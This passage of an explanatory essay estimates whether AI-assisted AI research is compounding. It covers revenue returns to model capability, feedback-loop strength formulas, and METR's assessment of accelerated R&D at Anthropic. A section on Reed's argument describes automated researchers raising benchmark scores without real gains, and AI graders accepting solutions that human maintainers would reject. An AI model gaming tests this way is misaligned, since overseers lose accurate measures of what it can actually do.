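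The rule also doesn't work over short periods. To explain Anthropic's growth, it would need a gain of about 6 ECI points in the second quarter of 2026 and 2.5 in the third, while the best models usually gain about 4 in a quarter. To isolate the effect of capability, a developer could give some customers a better model at the same price and measure how much more they use it than other customers use the old one. Developers routinely run tests like this when they change a product but rarely publish the results.

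### What a lead is worth

A customer who can choose between models will pay extra for the better one only up to the value it adds. On tasks worth $100 each, a model with a success rate five percentage points higher can charge at most $5 more per attempt than its rival. That premium disappears when the rival catches up.

A developer therefore has to recover much of its research spending while it is ahead. Suppose a new model costs $2 billion to develop, and customers use it for 100 million tasks a month at a premium of $5 per task. The developer recovers its spending in four months. If a rival releases an equally good model after two months and the premium disappears, the developer recovers only half. The next model might be a bigger advance and still earn less if competitors copy it sooner.

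Anthropic's accounts show some sign of this pressure. Price cuts that came with new models, together with contractual discounts, lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or over 3 percent of the quarter's revenue. But lower prices don't have to mean lower margins. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency, and that it preserved its margins. At that price, customers have to do 67 percent more tasks before Anthropic's revenue recovers. If they do 50 percent more, revenue falls by a tenth even though the amount of work done rises by half, so the fall in revenue would wrongly suggest that the better model had a negative real-world return.

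The $600 million is also a rough minimum for customers' gains, since those who would have bought the same amount at the old prices kept the difference. The full consumer surplus is surely much larger. In the GDPval estimates, OpenAI would collect less than a dollar for a GPT-5 attempt that saved the customer $54 on average, so its revenue would be less than 2 percent of the total benefit.

People who use AI without paying don't appear in revenue. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost Anthropic at most $640 million in the first half of 2026, but the benefit to free users could be many times higher or, for idle questions, lower. The surplus that Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated comes closer to measuring that benefit, but it reflects the value of having any chatbot at all. Someone who would want $50 a month to give up chatbots might not pay $1 to move from the second-best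 model to the best.

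## Do returns compound when AI is used to improve AI?

A developer can sell its best model and also use it to help build the next one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and says Anthropic has not reached that point. Returns can compound well before then, because a model that only assists researchers can still help them finish the next model sooner.

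### Two loops

Cunningham and colleagues describe two feedback loops in AI capability. In the research loop, a more capable model helps researchers find better training methods, which produce a more capable model from the same compute. In the economic loop, a more capable model earns more money, which pays for more chips and data.

Researchers usually find the easy improvements first, and in industries from farming to semiconductors, a steady rate of progress has required ever more research effort. When AI is used to improve AI, its help has to grow fast enough to offset this tendency for progress to slow down.

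Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up while the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. For the research loop, the condition is

r × u × s > 1.

Here r, the return to research, is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent. The second factor, u, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. The third, s, is the number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 2.72. If capability is again defined as e raised to the power of the ECI, all three are elasticities.

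Their product, the strength of the loop, works like k in Yudkowsky's reactor. At a strength of 0.5, a 10 percent improvement in methods leads to a further 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on, for a total of about 20 percent. At 1.2, the same improvement leads to a further 12 percent, then 14 percent, and the gains keep growing. Automating all research wouldn't guarantee a strength above 1, since automated researchers can also run out of easy improvements.

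The speed of a strong loop depends on how long each round takes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore includes the delay between a gain in capability and the resulting gain in research productivity. At a strength of 1.2, the gains double after about four rounds, which takes one year if each round lasts three months and eight years if each round lasts two years.

### An estimate of 9 percent and a threshold of 15

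To estimate r, Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume both tripled each year, so r is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. For s, they use the 6.5 points from the comparison of models' scores and compute. The condition then requires u to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

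Nobody has measured u directly. Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 percent per point, which makes the strength of the loop 0.56.

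The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Research gain needed per ECI point | Estimated gain per ECI point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' figures | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Methods improve 10 times a year instead of 3 | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
| Research effort grows 5 times a year instead of 3 | 23% | 9% | 0.38 |
| AI only doubles engineers' output | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
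| AI quadruples engineers' output, but they make up a third of research effort | 15% | 3% | 0.19 |

The row that crosses the threshold uses Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress. But at that rate, algorithmic progress would explain the best models' entire gain of about 15 ECI points a year, with none of it coming from the rapid growth in compute. With the other inputs unchanged, the loop reaches 1 only if algorithmic progress supplies about 13 of the 15 points.

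If the slope of 6.5 is too high, the original calculation could understate the strength of the loop. With a slope of 4, compute growing 4.5-fold a year would supply only 6 of the 15 points, and better methods would have to supply the other 9. The loop would then have a strength of about 0.7.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain in engineers' output is very likely an overestimate. They also note that people's work is only part of research. The last row uses the 2024 estimate that salaries were about a third of the cost of developing a model.

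The 9 percent figure is an average over 16 points, but the condition depends on the marginal return. Suppose the first 8 points raised research productivity by only 17 percent in total because early coding agents were clumsy. The last 8 would need to raise it 3.4-fold to reach the same overall gain, or more than 15 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

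### Why an acceleration could stop

AI helps more with some parts of research than others, so Cunningham and colleagues expect growth to come in spurts. Suppose a training run costs $10 million, half for a stage AI can make more efficient and half for one it can't. Making the first stage ten times as efficient saves $4.5 million. Another tenfold improvement saves only $450,000 more. Some improvements also have a low limit. For example, software that uses chips at 50 percent of their capacity can become at most twice as fast.

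A METR experiment found this pattern when agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, human work cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speedup. Agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. The curve comes from a single run. The Decoder also points out that the paper doesn't cover three newer models, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.

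Experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues suggest that some methods help only in bigger training runs. If so, the research loop could also stall if compute stays fixed. But AI researchers might look for methods that work well in small runs, which developers have had less reason to do while their compute was growing.

### Adding the economic loop

Revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 ECI points, or roughly 15 percent per point. If better models caused all of that growth and a developer spent a constant share of revenue on training compute, the economic loop would have a strength of about 1 (0.15 × 6.5). If better models caused half of the growth, the strength would be about 0.5.

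Cunningham and colleagues' condition adds the strengths of the two loops, plus a smaller contribution from compute for experiments and AI researchers. A research loop of 0.56 and an economic loop of 0.5 would total 1.06, so together they could sustain an acceleration that neither could alone. With a research loop of 0.19, the total would be only 0.69.

These figures apply to one firm that can buy more chips without raising their price. A whole industry can't, and it also has to find sites and electricity. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They expect large economic loops to be slower than the research loop. The economic loop is still weak for national economies because AI has added so little to output.

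Revenue growth has sped up, but that may not be a sign of compounding. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier developers other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue has grown 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. Total revenue therefore grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises, even if neither company's growth speeds up.

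### Better at AI research, but at what else?

Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capability, which helps AI research, from broad capability, which raises economic output. Using AI to improve AI requires only narrow capability. A model could keep getting better at finding efficient training methods, and build successors that are better still, while barely improving at running a factory or negotiating a contract. Narrow capability could therefore accelerate while the economy grows at its usual pace.

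This might happen because computers can check some work automatically. If an agent claims to have made a training run 5 percent faster, another run can test the claim. Testing a new negotiating strategy requires other people, and the result may take months. Much of mathematics and programming is also easy to check, so Cunningham and colleagues expect an uneven acceleration that includes those areas as well as AI research.

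*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating AI research won't quickly produce broad superhuman ability. Models improve at what they can practise, and for most jobs the internet contains descriptions of the work but no record of someone doing it. Reed compares this to learning chess from commentary without seeing the games. Automated researchers could also raise test scores without noticing that real performance had stayed the same. On one well-known programming benchmark, Reed reports, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that AI graders accept.

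One reply is that automated researchers might invent methods that learn from far fewer examples, or that let a model keep learning on the job. Cunningham and colleagues mention this as a way for narrow progress to become broad. Reed doubts that researchers could tell a good learning method from a bad one without testing it on a wide range of real problems. His argument is mostly conceptual, and recent results count somewhat against an extreme version of it. The best agent's success rate on the Remote Labor Index, which includes animation and architecture, rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year. But developers spent billions of dollars on data over that period, which is the slow and expensive route Reed expects.

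### Developers' own measures

Anthropic says that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1 percent in March. Claude "leads" an activity if it does most of the work while a person supervises. *Inteligența artificială își face urmași. Cât contribuie AI la construcția noilor variante* (Vlădescu, 2026) explains how the company got this figure. One Claude agent searched internal messages and documents and found about 15,000 activities. Another investigated how people had carried them out, and a third rated AI's contribution on a six-level scale. Claude did none of the activities fully autonomously.

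One reason to doubt the 26 percent figure is that Claude was rating Claude. The figure is also a count of activities, so a small fix weighs as much as the design of a training run. And the share of work Claude does doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If all activities took equally long, and Claude did its 26 percent instantly while the rest took as long as before, research would go only 35 percent faster.

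Anthropic also says that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' total output, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the new code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

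OpenAI's data are less impressive. The company published how often its models completed real research tasks, grouped by how long a person would need. Naam notes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the models succeeded without human help on only 86 percent of tasks in the shortest group, those under 15 minutes. At that rate, a model would complete a day's work of 32 such tasks without help less than 1 percent of the time. The models' 80% time horizon was about 15 minutes, and the July figure was no higher than the figure for the first seven months of 2026 as a whole. Naam would have expected about four hours based on GPT-5.6 Sol's ECI score.

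The models may have kept improving even though the success rate stayed flat, since researchers could have given better models harder tasks of the same length. Models that need help can also still be useful, since a researcher who steps in for five minutes may save three hours.

Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, which implies a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2. That is well below Cunningham and colleagues' 0.56, but close to the value in the last row of the table, where engineers make up a third of research effort.

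### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic said in a risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI (quoted in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026)). METR later checked the report using internal data and judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

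METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a higher estimate. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and studied its unreleased models' scores on the company's version of the ECI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

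METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI but calls that figure very uncertain. It thinks the true speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). Most of AI's contribution comes from helping people. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that AI still can't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

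Estimates of the acceleration vary with the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and an estimate of 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Including unreleased models also affects the estimate. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7, and METR got a higher figure because it included newer internal models. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged.

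The measure may also exaggerate the gain in broad capability, because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Some acceleration has causes other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that publishing what drives the speedup would help other developers go faster, and promised the company's own analysis within weeks (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question METR's independence because it relies on Anthropic's cooperation.

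Even a doubled pace of progress wouldn't show that the loop had become self-sustaining. In Cunningham and colleagues' equations, if human research effort and compute keep growing at their usual rates, a loop of constant strength L eventually multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − L), so a strength of 0.5 doubles it. If AI caused 80 percent of a 1.9-fold speedup, L is about 0.4. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the speedup would put L between 0.2 and 0.6.

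This conversion assumes that the new pace has settled. The strength could be lower if researchers are using up easy improvements, which would fit work by Garicano and Imas. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports their finding that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that ideas are probably getting harder to find. The strength could be higher if the newest models help much more than those of a year ago. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, though it isn't confident in that conclusion.

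In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research productivity really doubled, that would meet the 15 percent threshold as long as the two models were less than about 4.5 ECI points apart. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

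Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial to measure what extra capability adds. If some research teams used a developer's newest model and others used one 4 ECI points behind, the teams with the newest model would have to do about 85 percent more research to meet the threshold.
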